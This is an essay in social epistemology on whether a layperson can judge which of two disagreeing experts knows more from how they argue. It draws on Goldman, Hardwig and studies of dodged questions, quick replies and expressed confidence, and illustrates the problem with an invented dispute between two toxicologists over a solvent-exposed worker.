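# Argumentative Performance as a Layperson's Cue to the Better Expert

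## The layperson between two disagreeing experts

Argumentative performance is how a speaker conducts an argument, including whether she answers objections, what she offers when someone challenges her claims, and whether her opponent manages to answer her. Philosophers who study testimony, or believing things because other people say them, have asked whether a layperson can use it as a cue to which of two disagreeing experts knows more. The question arises when nonspecialists must act on specialist advice, such as when a patient gets two diagnoses, jurors hear opposing expert witnesses, or a television audience watches a scientist argue with a critic. These people can watch the exchange even though they can't check the medicine or the chemistry.

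Alvin Goldman (2001), who named the modern version of the problem in *Experts*, traces the worry behind it to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

In an invented case, a man who has cleaned metal parts with a degreasing solvent for six years has lost the feeling in his feet. Two toxicologists disagree about the cause. Keller thinks the solvent damaged his nerves, but Moss thinks it did not and suspects diabetes. They argue for an hour in front of a listener who knows no toxicology. Keller says the worker breathed enough vapour to cause the harm, and Moss replies that the air measurements come from a single bad day. When Moss points out that two men at the same bench are healthy, Keller moves on without answering. By the end, Moss has replied to everything Keller raised, while Keller has left most of Moss's points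 unanswered. The listener can't tell whether any of the replies was good, but still has to decide which expert to believe more, if either.

In Goldman's terms, the listener is a *novice* because he has no opinions about toxicology, or none he trusts enough to settle the dispute. Keller and Moss are *putative experts* because they claim expertise, whether or not they have it. The *novice/2-expert problem* is whether the listener can justifiably trust one of them more than the other.

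### Hardwig and blind trust

Goldman wrote partly in reply to John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), which argues that laypeople depend on experts far more deeply than philosophers like to admit. Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, yet he has no evidence for either, and life is too short to collect evidence for everything he believes. He relies instead on experts, and describes this as layperson B having good reasons to believe that expert A has good reasons to believe a proposition *p*. B can have these reasons even if B hasn't done the research, couldn't do it, and doesn't understand A's results. Hardwig thinks B's belief is still rational, because otherwise, he argues, people's beliefs would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

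B, the layperson, cannot check what A, the expert, says. By asking the right questions B might catch a few obvious quacks, but it generally takes a doctor's knowledge to confirm that a doctor is incompetent. If B thinks of an objection that seems devastating, only someone with A's training can tell whether it is, so B has to let A dismiss it. B can ask other experts to rank A, but then B depends on them too. The only challenge Hardwig leaves to laypeople is an attack on the person, a claim that the expert is lying, has an interest in the outcome, or is covering for colleagues. He notes that such attacks matter more coming from a layperson than from a peer, because peers can test the arguments themselves.

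The argument so far concerns a layperson facing one expert, or several who agree. Hardwig concedes that a layperson has no method for deciding between experts who disagree. A rational layperson will suspend belief or, if that is impossible, settle on a belief on an "admittedly nonrational basis". He qualifies this slightly in a footnote, where he says that if some ranking of experts is available, the layperson can defer to the best of them, though the best sometimes disagree too. So a listener who has good reason to think that Keller has reasons for her view, and equally good reason to think the same of Moss, has no rational way to choose between them.

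The word "blind" comes from a later paper of Hardwig's, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991). Goldman reports that Hardwig first calls trust in experts "at least partially blind" there and then drops the qualifier. Goldman takes the word to imply that a layperson cannot be rationally justified in trusting an expert, a kind of skepticism. That view is harsher than anything in the 1985 paper, where Hardwig insists that deference is rational. A kinder reading is that B trusts blindly in that B cannot see A's reasons and has to assume they exist.

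Critics have disputed Hardwig's claim that B has no evidence for *p*. Hardwig defends it by observing that the case for *p* gets no stronger when B finds out that A has evidence, and that a chain of people citing one another must end in someone who has investigated the matter. Ben Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, replies that B's good reason to think that A has good reasons is itself evidence for *p*. Almassi seems to be right about a listener choosing between two speakers. Learning that Moss has studied the worker's records gives the listener more evidence, even though it adds nothing to the total toxicological evidence. Boaz Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, describe a wider group of critics, including Goldman, who hold that laypeople usually have indirect evidence of this sort, such as evidence of an informant's competence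 or past success. They also present Miller's defence of Hardwig, which is that scientists sometimes announce results based on defective evidence, and listeners cannot tell them from scientists whose evidence is sound, so whatever turns trust into knowledge must lie partly outside the listener's mind. That may be right about knowledge, but it does not settle whether a listener who falls short of knowledge can still have better grounds for trusting one speaker than another.

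Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij (2016), by contrast, asks in *Is There a Problem with Cognitive Outsourcing?* what is so bad about blind trust. He imagines Ted, who believes whatever certain online sources tell him and knows nothing about their credentials. If the sources are reliable, Ted ends up with true beliefs, and Ahlstrom-Vij argues that improving people's sources is often no harder than improving their judgment. This is a fair point about Ted, but it doesn't help the listener once the argument has begun, because Keller and Moss contradict each other and he cannot believe them both.

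### Choosing while remaining a novice

Goldman makes a similar point about the view, held by Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, that a hearer may accept what someone tells him unless he has stronger reasons against it, even if he knows nothing about the speaker. Even if they are right, Goldman argues, the listener starts out equally entitled to believe Keller and Moss. He can see that their claims are incompatible, so he cannot be entitled, all things considered, to believe both. To break the tie, the listener must learn something about the two speakers or about what other people think.

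Goldman asks whether novices can make justified choices between rival experts while remaining novices. He assumes that time, cost or ability keeps the novice from becoming an expert, for example by taking a toxicology course, before having to judge. The question is also comparative, so the novice only needs grounds for giving Moss's view more credence than Keller's, not for accepting it outright.

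Scientists can judge their colleagues by what the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher calls calibration. A chemist checks another chemist's claims against her own opinions in chemistry, or against those of a third chemist whom she has already checked. A novice has nothing of his own to calibrate with, and Goldman suggests that he is more like a juror hearing two eyewitnesses to a crime. Without any prior opinion about what happened, the juror may be able to tell which witness was in a position to know, by finding out whether each was really at the scene and how good her eyesight is. Goldman asks whether a novice can do anything comparable when the witnesses are experts who claim to have seen the solution to a technical problem.

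### What makes someone an expert

Goldman defines expertise in terms of truth. An expert in a field has more true beliefs about it, fewer false ones, or both, than the vast majority of people. She must also have a substantial body of true beliefs, because most people may be wrong about many things in the field, and avoiding two or three of their errors doesn't make someone an expert. Goldman admits that this threshold is vague. Finally, she must be able to find the relevant part of what she knows and use it to work out true answers to new questions. The reason this worker lost the feeling in his feet isn't in any textbook. Keller and Moss each claim to have worked it out by applying their knowledge and methods, and the listener wants to know who knows more or has applied her knowledge better.

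Goldman also distinguishes a field's primary questions from its secondary ones, which matters for anyone who judges experts by their arguments. The primary questions are those its researchers mainly want to answer, such as whether a given solvent harms nerves and at what dose. The secondary questions concern the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. An expert in the strong sense has extensive true beliefs about both. People may also use "expert" in a weak sense for someone who knows only the state of the evidence and the debate. A toxicologist who is an expert only in the weak sense might have read every study, drawn the wrong conclusion from most of them, and still have a reply to every objection.

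Other philosophers tie expertise less closely to truth. For Hardwig, experts are people who have carried out sustained and systematic inquiry, and their views are less likely to be mistaken than a layperson's but need not be true. Thomas Grundmann, in his chapter *Experts*, objects to truth-based definitions with the case of Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician for a friend. Max takes every question to his friend, so his answers are nearly always true. He is competent in a sense, but he is clearly not a mathematician. Grundmann therefore defines an expert as someone who has more evidence about a field than most people and better skills in reasoning from it, and enough of both to be competent. On this definition, a good reply to an objection displays expertise fairly directly, because it draws on evidence and reasoning. On Goldman's definition, the reply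 is only a sign of expertise, which requires a stock of true beliefs. But Goldman's definition is tied to what the listener ultimately wants, which is the truth about the solvent.

Being an expert is also different from being a *reputational expert*, Goldman's term for someone whom people widely believe to be an expert, whether or not she is. Grundmann gives two obvious mismatches, the unrecognised genius and the charlatan, and one that is harder to spot, the scientist who has outlived her competence. His example of the last is Peter Duesberg, who became famous as a virologist and later denied that a virus causes AIDS. The listener can infer from Moss's professorship that she has a reputation as an expert. He hopes that it is also evidence of her knowledge, and often it is.

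### Statements the listener cannot check

A listener who could verify what Keller and Moss say would not need to look at how they say it. Goldman divides an expert's statements into two classes to explain why the listener mostly cannot verify them. *Esoteric* statements belong to the field of expertise, and a novice cannot check for himself whether they are true. *Exoteric* statements he can check, at the time or later. An argument between experts usually contains both.

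Esoteric statements come in two kinds. Goldman calls a statement semantically esoteric if the novice does not understand it, typically because of its vocabulary. "The liver oxidises the solvent to a gamma-diketone" would be one for the listener. A statement is epistemically esoteric if the novice understands it but cannot check it. "Nobody exposed to this concentration for six years has ever developed nerve damage" has no difficult words, but the listener has not read the studies, so if Keller denies it he cannot say who is right. A patient explanation may help him understand the first statement, but it will not let him check the second. An expert who speaks plainly can therefore leave a novice feeling that he has followed an argument when he could not test any of its premises.

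The layperson has the same difficulty judging how well premises support a conclusion. Suppose both toxicologists accept that two men at the same bench are healthy. Moss thinks this is strong evidence that the solvent is not to blame, while Keller may think people differ so much in how they break down the solvent that the men's health is almost no evidence. The fact is exoteric, since the listener could meet the two men, but judging how strongly it supports Moss's conclusion requires toxicology.

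Whether a statement is esoteric depends on what the hearer is in a position to know, and that can change. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only have guessed whether this was true, but people outdoors in Santa Fe on that day will be able to check by looking up. If Keller predicts that the worker will regain some feeling within a year of leaving the workshop, the listener can find out in a year whether she was right, but he has to make up his mind now.

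### From the exchange to the disputed claim

Goldman lists five sources of evidence a novice might use: the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals', agreement from other putative experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (including the credentials the experts have earned), evidence of the experts' interests and biases, and their past track records. The experts' arguments are the subject here, but Goldman does not think them the strongest source; he suggests that track records may be. Grundmann doubts that success in debate carries any substantial weight and would have the layperson rely on the consensus among scientists instead. But the layperson may have neither track records nor a relevant consensus. Goldman remarks that a juror cannot go out and gather the witnesses' track records, and a consensus of toxicologists about solvents in general may not extend to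 this worker's case. The juror does have the arguments, provided he hears the debate or reads a detailed account of it rather than a two-line newspaper summary.

He might try to follow those arguments to their conclusion, but their esoteric premises make that difficult. He could instead infer from how Moss argued that what she said is probably true, and that inference has three steps.

The first step is from the exchange to what the listener perceives in it. He thinks he noticed that Moss answered Keller's points and that Keller did not answer Moss's. He certainly heard replies, but it may take a toxicologist to judge whether each one met the objection or only sounded like an answer.

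The listener then infers from the two performances that Moss knows more. Goldman describes this second link as an inference to the best explanation, because the listener thinks Moss's greater knowledge best explains the difference between the performances. But Moss may instead have had more practice at debating, or Keller may have thought the point about the healthy workmates too weak to spend time on.

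The third link leads from greater knowledge to truth. Goldman's definition of an expert nearly guarantees that someone who knows more about a subject is right more often across the field as a whole, but on a single disputed question that person is only more likely to be right. Moss may know more toxicology than Keller and still be wrong about this worker, because she misread one blood test or because the company that makes the solvent pays her fee.

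## Believing an argument and believing the arguer

Goldman distinguishes two ways an expert's argument can justify a listener in believing its conclusion. In *direct argumentative justification*, the listener is justified in believing the conclusion because he has become justified in believing the argument's premises and in believing that they strongly support the conclusion. In *indirect argumentative justification*, he infers from how the expert argued that she has more expertise than her opponent, and from this that her conclusion is probably correct.

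Moss argues that the solvent is not to blame, partly on the grounds that the two men at the same bench are healthy. The listener has direct justification for her conclusion if he is justified in believing that the men are healthy, that they breathed the same air, and that harmful air would probably have made them ill too. He has indirect justification if he noticed that Moss had a reply to everything Keller raised, took this as a sign that Moss knows more toxicology, and concluded that she is probably right. He would still have this indirect justification if he forgot what Moss's replies were.

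A listener can have direct justification without checking everything himself. Goldman allows that a speaker's endorsement of an argument may help justify the hearer in believing its premises, so a student who takes a melting point from her chemistry teacher and reasons from it can be directly justified in her conclusion. Direct justification depends on the content of the argument, so the discoveries that weaken it can differ from those that weaken the listener's reason to think one speaker knows more. If researchers found that people differ greatly in how they break down the solvent, the healthy workmates would be weaker evidence, and the listener's direct justification would weaken too. If he learned that Keller had a high fever during the argument, any direct justification would stay the same, but he would have much less reason to think that Moss knows more.

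### Dialectical superiority

Goldman illustrates the indirect kind with two experts, E1 and E2. Whenever E2 offers evidence for her conclusion, E1 presents an *ostensible rebuttal*, a reply that looks like an answer whether or not it is a good one. E2 never manages to rebut E1's evidence. The novice cannot tell whether E1's rebuttals are true, or how strongly E1's unrebutted evidence supports E1's conclusion, so the arguments give him no direct justification. But E1 seems to do better in "formal" dialectical terms. Goldman calls this *dialectical superiority*, and thinks the novice may reasonably take it as an inconclusive sign that E1 has more information about the field, a better method for using it, or both. He does not mean mere debating skill, and he regards quick and smooth replies as a much weaker sign.

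The example is simpler than most real arguments because E2 never replies, and a novice can notice silence as well as an expert can. Keller answers only a few of Moss's points. If those were the ones that mattered, a toxicologist might think she won the exchange. The listener can count her replies but can't judge how much each one matters, so the more mixed the record is, the less he can learn from counting.

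### From performance to expertise to truth

On the indirect route, the listener infers that Moss has expertise because that best explains her performance. From her expertise he infers that she is more likely than Keller to have endorsed the true conclusion. A listener with direct justification may also use inference to the best explanation, for instance if he accepts Moss's argument that diabetes best explains why the man's feet are numb. But that inference is about the man's feet rather than the two toxicologists.

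Moss's performance is evidence only that she knows more than Keller, and both might know very little. Grundmann holds that a layperson who identifies someone as an expert is justified in deferring to her judgments in the field, whatever other reasons he has. But his definition of an expert and Goldman's both require a minimum of competence, and outarguing Keller does not show that Moss has it. The listener needs some other reason to think she does, such as her professorship.

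What exactly Moss concludes also matters. She and Keller disagree about whether the solvent damaged the man's nerves, so one of them must be right, and if Moss is more likely to be right than Keller, her answer is probably true. But diabetes is only one of several other possible causes. Suppose the listener is 40 per cent confident that the solvent is to blame, 25 per cent confident that it is diabetes, and 35 per cent confident that it is something else, such as drink or vitamin deficiency. He then thinks Moss is probably right that the solvent is not to blame, but he considers Keller's diagnosis of solvent damage more likely than Moss's diagnosis of diabetes.

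### Reasons for thinking that someone has reasons

Goldman agrees with Hardwig that a novice usually lacks the expert's reasons, which Goldman calls R. The novice also does not know most of the *defeaters*, the considerations that would undermine the expert's argument, or the further considerations that would answer them. But a novice without R may still have different reasons, R\*, for believing that the expert has good reasons, or better reasons than her opponent.

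Moss's R might include blood-sugar results, the pattern of the numbness and what she knows about how solvent damage progresses. The listener's R\* is that she had an answer whenever Keller challenged her. He has to hear some of Moss's premises to get R\*, as Goldman notes, but he does not have to share her justification for believing them. Similarly, a tourist who speaks no Hungarian can tell which of his friends speaks it better by watching which one the waiter understands.

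Hardwig had already allowed that a layperson can have R\* for a single expert. Goldman adds that comparative R\* is possible, though he doesn't claim that laypeople always have it or can easily get it.

Even when the listener has R\*, it won't do everything that R would. Leefmann and Lesle, in *Knowledge from Scientific Expert Testimony without Epistemic Trust*, argue that people want knowledge partly so that they can justify their beliefs to others with plausible reasons. They are objecting to Goldman's suggestion that a novice can verify an expert's claim by waiting to see whether it comes true, but their point seems to apply here too. If the worker's wife asks the listener why he doubts that the solvent did it, he can only tell her about Moss. If she raises an objection that Keller never made, he won't know the answer.

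### What each route requires

The listener cannot check most of Moss's premises, and checking them might not be enough. Dillon (2018), in *Expertise on Trial*, adapts an example from a case that reached the US Supreme Court. Bob, a chain smoker with a family history of lung cancer, worked for 18 years as an electrician around PCBs, chemicals used in electrical transformers. He gets lung cancer, and two medical professors think PCBs could have caused it, citing mouse studies and reinterpretations of human data. Dillon asks what a lay reader should do if two equally well-credentialed doctors read the same studies and came to the opposite conclusion. The reader could believe everything the studies report and still not know which side to believe, because the doctors disagree about what those studies support.

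A further difficulty is that a non-expert has too little background knowledge to notice what would defeat a scientific claim. In Leefmann and Lesle's contrasting example, anyone can see that a person is wrong to say it is 5 pm when the sun is at its highest point. They argue that a hearer who could spot what defeats a scientific claim would be on the same level as the expert, and so not a non-expert. This is too strong, because novices do catch some errors, but it holds for most of what Keller and Moss say.

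Some writers infer that novices should not choose between experts. Ribeiro's *No Need to Toss a Coin* describes sceptics about expert testimony in court, who argue that non-experts lack the capacity to judge conflicting testimony and so can never reach justifiable conclusions on its merits. That is a good argument against the direct route, but a novice could still have a justified preference between the experts unless the indirect route is closed too. Watson's *Expert Authority and Objectivity* (2025) argues that non-experts should suspend judgment when specialists in the same field disagree about the facts, since only genuine experts can cancel one another out. One example is the disagreement between British and American health bodies about the safety of COVID-19 vaccines for children aged 12 to 15. Suspending judgment seems right there if nothing a layperson could observe separated the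 two bodies, but less obviously right if one side has left the other's objections unanswered.

On the indirect route, the listener does not have to judge premises, support or defeaters, but Moss's superior knowledge must be a likelier explanation of the performance than the alternatives. Moss may have done better because she testifies every month, or because the chairman gave her the last word, and the listener can look into these possibilities without knowing any toxicology. But Keller may have ignored the healthy workmates because any toxicologist would think the point negligible. To rule this out, the listener would have to know how strongly the workmates' health supports Moss's conclusion, which he could not judge on the direct route either.

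Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, makes a general objection of this kind. Goldman and his successors want novices to assess the experts because novices cannot assess the issue. Levy replies that novices cannot use the proposed criteria well enough to benefit without making the judgments they were trying to avoid. This seems partly right for argumentative performance. Novices would have to assess the issue to tell whether an expert's silence showed contempt for a weak objection, but not to take account of a fever or the chairman's favouritism.

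### Errors a novice can catch

Mistakes that a listener can detect himself fall between the two routes. Suppose Keller says that the man breathed the vapour for about 15,000 hours. The listener multiplies eight hours a day by five days, 48 weeks and six years, and gets 11,520. Keller's figure is wrong, although 11,520 hours might still be enough to damage the man's nerves. But if both toxicologists have said that vapour of this strength does no harm in under 12,000 hours, the listener can accept that threshold because they agree on it, and conclude from his own arithmetic that the vapour was not the cause. He then has direct justification on a question of toxicology, though he is still a novice. Levy allows for something like this in a footnote, which suggests that judging between rival answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out from scratch, since the judge can build on what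 the experts agree about.

The slip is weak evidence about Keller, because good toxicologists sometimes make multiplication errors. A misquotation, by contrast, can be nearly irrelevant to the issue but quite informative about the speaker. Suppose Moss says that an inspector found the workshop's ventilation "adequate", and the listener has the inspector's report, which says "adequate in summer only". Moss may hardly have needed that premise. But much of what she says about toxicology also consists of reports of documents, and the listener cannot look those up. He has learned something about her care or honesty, though, not about how much she knows. Goldman treats bias as a separate source of evidence for this sort of reason. The listener may trust Moss less and still think she knows more toxicology than Keller.

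A false exoteric premise can be evidence of both kinds. If the listener knows one of the supposedly healthy workmates, and the man has been complaining of numb hands, then Moss's argument fails and Keller's explanation gains some support. It is hard to say how much, because hands go numb for many reasons. Moss also either failed to check or chose not to mention the symptom.

A contradiction shows that at least one of two statements is false, but not which one, and novices can easily hear a contradiction where there is none. Keller might say that the man's exposure was low and his dose high. This sounds inconsistent in everyday English, but toxicologists use "exposure" for contact with a substance and "dose" for the amount that enters the body, and a solvent can enter through the skin as well as the lungs.

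An error of this sort generally counts against the argument but leaves the conclusion open. Keller could have got every sum wrong and still be right about the solvent. The arithmetic settled more in this case only because the corrected figure, together with the agreed threshold, bore on the question itself.

### Recognising a successful rebuttal

A novice can catch some bad replies in this way, but recognising a good one is harder. Moss answers Keller's claim about the vapour by saying that the air measurements come from a single bad day. The listener could check the date on the measurements and ask the foreman whether the day was unusual. But the reply succeeds only if Keller has no other good evidence of how much solvent the man absorbed. If the results of a urine test or the condition of his nerves would show it, her argument still stands, and it takes a toxicologist to know that. To recognise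 that the rebuttal succeeds, the listener must be justified in believing its premises and in thinking that they undermine Keller's argument, which amounts to direct argumentative justification for the conclusion that her argument fails. So unless a reply rests on things he can check, the novice needs the knowledge that the direct route requires to recognise its success. Hearing the other side's expert may not help much either, since Levett and Kovera, in *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors*, found that an opposing expert made jurors sceptical of all expert testimony instead of alerting them to its flaws.

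The inference to Moss's expertise therefore usually has to start from ostensible rebuttals, which weakens it. Greater knowledge would explain very well why she gave good answers, but it explains less well why she merely replied each time, since anyone willing to keep talking can do that. Levy also objects that a convincing-sounding rebuttal shows only familiarity with the issues and rhetorical skill.

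The listener can improve his evidence by watching Keller. She is, or claims to be, a toxicologist, and she has a motive to expose a bad reply, so she would probably say so if the remark about the single bad day were nonsense. If she concedes the point, he has an expert's word, given against her own side, that the rebuttal worked, and he can understand a concession without knowing any toxicology. But this evidence depends on Keller's competence, so the more convinced he becomes that she knows little, the weaker the evidence he gets from her finding nothing wrong with Moss's replies.

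## Unanswered objections, full answers and quick replies as signs of knowledge

Besides counting replies, the listener can notice how long each toxicologist takes to respond, whether she answers her opponent's question, and how sure she sounds. Goldman considers unanswered points inconclusive, but he ranks them above quickness and smoothness, which he calls "far more tenuous" signs. He gives no experimental evidence for this ranking, but psychologists have studied most of these features separately.

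### Points left unanswered

Knowledge helps a speaker answer objections partly because most objections in a field are old. Moss has probably met Keller's point about vapour levels before and read other toxicologists' replies to it. If an objection is new to her, she still knows where such arguments tend to go wrong. Both toxicologists want to win, and silence looks bad, so when Keller says nothing about the healthy workmates, one likely reason is that she has no answer.

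Keller may also leave a point unanswered for innocent reasons. She may accept that it is true and think her case survives it, or nobody may know the answer. If toxicologists cannot yet explain why one worker falls ill and the man beside him does not, a well-informed speaker may pass over the question, while someone who knows less makes something up.

The order in which people speak also matters. Bailenson and Rips (1996), in *Informal Reasoning and Burden of Proof*, had people read dialogues in which two speakers disagreed and choose which speaker had the greater burden of proof. Readers put more of the burden on whoever made the first claim, and sometimes put less on a speaker who ended with a challenge such as "What's your evidence?" *Reasoning Dialogues*, a review of such findings, concludes that people's judgments of each arguer's burden depend on the structure of the conversation as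 well as the content of the claims.

Suppose Keller opens by saying that the solvent damaged the man's nerves, and the chairman calls time just after Moss asks for her evidence. The listener may think that Keller has more left to prove, although Moss has shown no knowledge of toxicology. This is partly reasonable, because someone who makes a claim usually owes reasons for it. But if Moss had spoken first and blamed diabetes, the burden might have shifted towards her, and neither woman would have known any more or less. The readers were judging who had the burden of proof, not who knew more, so we can only guess that they would also have thought the first speaker less expert. Only a mild version of that guess seems plausible to me. A listener who feels that Keller still owes a proof will probably hold it against her to some extent.

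A speaker can also ask "What's your evidence?" about any claim, so asking it requires no knowledge of the subject. Moss at least had to find out who worked at the same bench before he could point out that two men there are healthy. The listener would therefore do better to ignore bare challenges, and any objection that came too late for a reply, when he compares what each speaker left unanswered.

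### Answers to a different question

A speaker who doesn't know the answer to a question can admit it, or can talk about a related topic and hope that nobody notices. Rogers and Norton, in *The Artful Dodger*, tested whether listeners notice. They showed 333 people a four-minute clip of a mock political debate in which the second speaker always gave the same answer, about universal health care. Some viewers heard the moderator ask him about health care, and others heard a question about illegal drug use. Viewers then chose, from four options, the question he had been asked. Of those who heard the health care question, 85 per cent chose correctly, against 45 per cent of those who heard the drugs question. Guessing would have given 25 per cent. The answer was clearly about health care, since 94 per cent of a separate group of 48 people who read it on paper matched it to that topic.

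A cruder dodge was easier to spot. In a second experiment, 243 people heard an audio version. Of those who heard the drugs question, 54 per cent remembered it, compared with 70 per cent when the moderator asked about the War on Terror instead. The second figure was not significantly below the 82 per cent for the health care question, which the speaker answered. Listeners also rated how far they trusted and liked the speaker and how honest and capable he seemed. On a combined scale from 1 to 6, he scored 3.46 when he answered the question, 3.28 when he dodged the drugs question and 2.75 when he dodged the one about terrorism. The first two scores did not differ significantly, so the subtle dodge did little or no harm to his ratings.

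Viewers remembered the question better when something drew their attention to it. In Rogers and Norton's first experiment, 69 per cent of viewers told to watch for whether the speakers answered their questions recalled the drugs question, compared with 39 per cent of those given no particular instruction and 25 per cent of those told to think about whether they liked the speakers. In a fourth experiment, with 288 people, keeping the text of the question on the screen raised recall after a dodge from 39 to 88 per cent. The effect size, phi, was 0.50, on a scale from 0 (the text made no difference) to 1 (it made all the difference).

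These experiments measured memory for the question, so some viewers may have noticed the dodge and then forgotten what the question was. The viewers were also watching a politician and had no decision to make. The listener has more reason to concentrate, but his task is harder. Suppose Keller asks whether six years at half the measured vapour level could harm the nerves, and Moss explains at length why the measurements were too high. Her answer sounds relevant because it is about vapour levels, and the listener may well think she has answered the question. If he had written the question down, he could see that she never said what half the level would do.

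Sometimes, though, the layperson cannot tell whether an answer is relevant without knowing some toxicology. If Keller asks about the air and Moss talks about urine, she may be changing the subject, or she may be giving the better answer, because urine can show how much solvent entered the body. An expert may also answer a different question on purpose because the original one was based on a mistake.

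The length of an answer also does not help much by itself, because speakers who know the subject can give a lot of detail, but so can speakers who make it up. Detail is more useful when the listener can check some of it, such as the name of a study or the date of an inspection, because a speaker who is inventing details then risks being caught with each one she adds.

### Quickness and smoothness

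Goldman treats a quick reply as a sign of knowledge because it suggests that the speaker already knew the opponent's point and had worked out a counterargument. But he adds that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are, so he calls the proper use of indirect argumentative justification "a very delicate matter".

There is some experimental support for the first half of what he says. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, had pairs of students choose which of two shapes was closer in size to a target shape. The members of a pair saw the same two shapes but, without knowing it, slightly different targets. On each of the main trials one member's target was close in size to one of the shapes, which gave her strong evidence, and the other's was midway between the two, which gave him weak evidence. They conferred,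 and each then wrote down an answer. In the third of their three experiments, with 78 students, Pulford and colleagues recorded who spoke first and who was first to suggest an answer. A student with strong evidence suggested the answer first on 73 per cent of trials and a student with weak evidence on 27 per cent. The effect was large, with a partial eta squared of 0.61. (This measure is the share of the variation in a result that a factor accounts for, after setting aside what other factors explain.)

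Speaking first was a weaker sign of knowledge than answering first. Students with strong evidence spoke first on 64 per cent of trials, and those with weak evidence on 36 per cent, but first remarks that gave no answer were often prompts such as "So which one do you think?" Pulford and colleagues also cite Kimble and Seidel (1991), who found that people answered trivia questions faster when they were more confident, even with no audience to impress.

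However, students who tended to suggest an answer first also tended to get their way, and the correlation was about as strong when their evidence was weak (0.43) as when it was strong (0.40). Speed was a sign of knowledge, but it also seems to have helped people with little knowledge prevail. The students also had little chance to prepare, because they had at most three minutes to discuss each pair of shapes and write down their answers, whereas an expert witness may have heard the same objection at six earlier trials. If Moss answers at once, she may have understood the issue for twenty years, or she may have learned the reply last week. Keller might pause because she is thinking of exceptions that a less knowledgeable speaker wouldn't know.

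There is less reason to treat smooth delivery as a sign of knowledge. In their third experiment, with 275 people, Rogers and Norton added a version in which the speaker answered the health care question in the same words but with pauses, "um"s and "uh"s. Listeners rated him 2.78 on the six-point scale, compared with 3.31 for the fluent version. Even the fluent answer to the wrong question scored 3.24, about 0.38 standard deviations above the hesitant answer to the right one, a small to moderate effect. The scale combines liking and trust with judgments of capability, so listeners may not have thought that the hesitant speaker knew less. But the words were the same in both versions of the right answer, so its content doesn't explain the lower score.

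### Expressed confidence

People with good evidence usually feel surer than people without it, so if they speak as confidently as they feel, a listener can use their confidence to judge their evidence. Psychologists call this rule of thumb the confidence heuristic. Pulford and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether better evidence makes people more confident and whether that confidence makes them more persuasive. In the first, students in pairs each had to find a suspect among nine photographs using a computer-generated police portrait, but only one member of each pair had a portrait that was a good likeness.

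| Experiment | Students | Task | Mean confidence out of 100, with strong and weak evidence | Trials on which a student brought the partner round, with strong and weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | Faces | 70 and 57 | 61% and 32% |
| 2 | 82 | Shapes | 84 and 68 | 86% and 8% |
| 3 | 78 | Shapes, in person or by instant message | 82 and 71 | 85% and 10% |

The partial eta squared for the effect of evidence on confidence was 0.49, 0.56 and 0.32 in the three experiments. The students rated their confidence after conferring, so a student with weak evidence had often just heard a more confident partner's view. Evidence made a larger difference to confidence when people worked alone. In a pilot study with 32 participants, those who picked the right face from a good portrait were 71 per cent confident on average, compared with 38 per cent for those who picked a wrong face from a poor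 portrait.

The better-informed students were more confident, and their partners mostly followed them. But every student had strong evidence on some trials and weak evidence on others, so the comparison is between the same people when they were well informed and when they were not. This is good evidence that Moss would sound surer about a question she understood than about one she didn't. It is much weaker evidence that whichever of Keller and Moss sounds surer is better informed, because people also differ in temperament. Most personality measures made no detectable difference to who prevailed. In the third experiment, though, students who were more dominant and less open were more persuasive when their evidence was weak, and neither trait mattered when it was strong.

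The students also had a common interest. If both chose the right answer, each earned 40p; if they agreed on a wrong one, each earned 20p; and if they disagreed, neither earned anything. A student who bluffed would have put her own earnings at risk. Pulford and colleagues limit the heuristic to such situations. As a contrast, they give the example of a used-car dealer, whose assurance that a car is good for five more years will not impress a sensible customer. They leave open whether the heuristic works when people are partly competing. Keller and Moss are competing outright, and each gains if the listener overestimates how sure she is entitled to be.

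Outside the laboratory game, listeners sometimes reward too much confidence. Pulford and colleagues cite work by Price and Stone, who found that people choosing stocks preferred overconfident financial advisers. The prospect of getting caught might discourage overconfidence. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* describes two experiments with college students in which an error could damage a confident witness's credibility more than an unconfident one's. The students were judging whether each witness's confidence suited her knowledge. Sounding confident is therefore risky only if the listener finds out that the speaker was wrong. The listener can catch Keller in an arithmetic error but will seldom catch either expert in a mistake about toxicology, so for most of the hour they risk very little by sounding certain.

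### Brewer on demeanour

The legal scholar Scott Brewer discussed many of these signs under the heading of demeanour in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998). He asks how judges and jurors with no scientific training could be justified in preferring one scientific witness to another. As Dillon summarises it, Brewer considers four methods. Laypeople could second-guess the science, which he dismisses quickly. They could look for failures of ordinary rationality, such as self-contradiction, but only a small proportion of an expert's failures will be obvious enough for them to see. They could compare credentials, but opposing witnesses often have equally good ones, and someone has to decide whose credentials count. They could go by demeanour, but Brewer thinks nobody has reason to connect a witness's persuasive manner with how well warranted her claims are. He concludes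 that when sincere experts with similar credentials disagree, a nonexpert will on average do no better than a coin toss.

Many people nonetheless believe that demeanour is informative. In a speech, *At a Glance Keynote Address*, the senior British judge Leggatt reports a poll of about 200 people in which 85 per cent said that a witness's demeanour may offer important information about honesty. But an honest witness may know very little. *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* describes researchers' model of expert witness credibility, which combines confidence, likeability, knowledge and trustworthiness. On this model, a witness can become more credible by seeming more confident or likeable, without seeming more knowledgeable.

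Goldman also reports Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. Brewer's examples are the age of the sophists, who taught persuasion for a fee in ancient Greece, and modern adversarial legal systems, in which each side brings its own witnesses. A market can mislead the listener even if nobody trains the witnesses. Suppose the company that makes the solvent interviews ten equally knowledgeable toxicologists who share the same view, and hires Moss, the best speaker among them. The worker's lawyer can afford to interview only two before hiring Keller. Moss will probably be more polished than Keller because the company had a larger budget.

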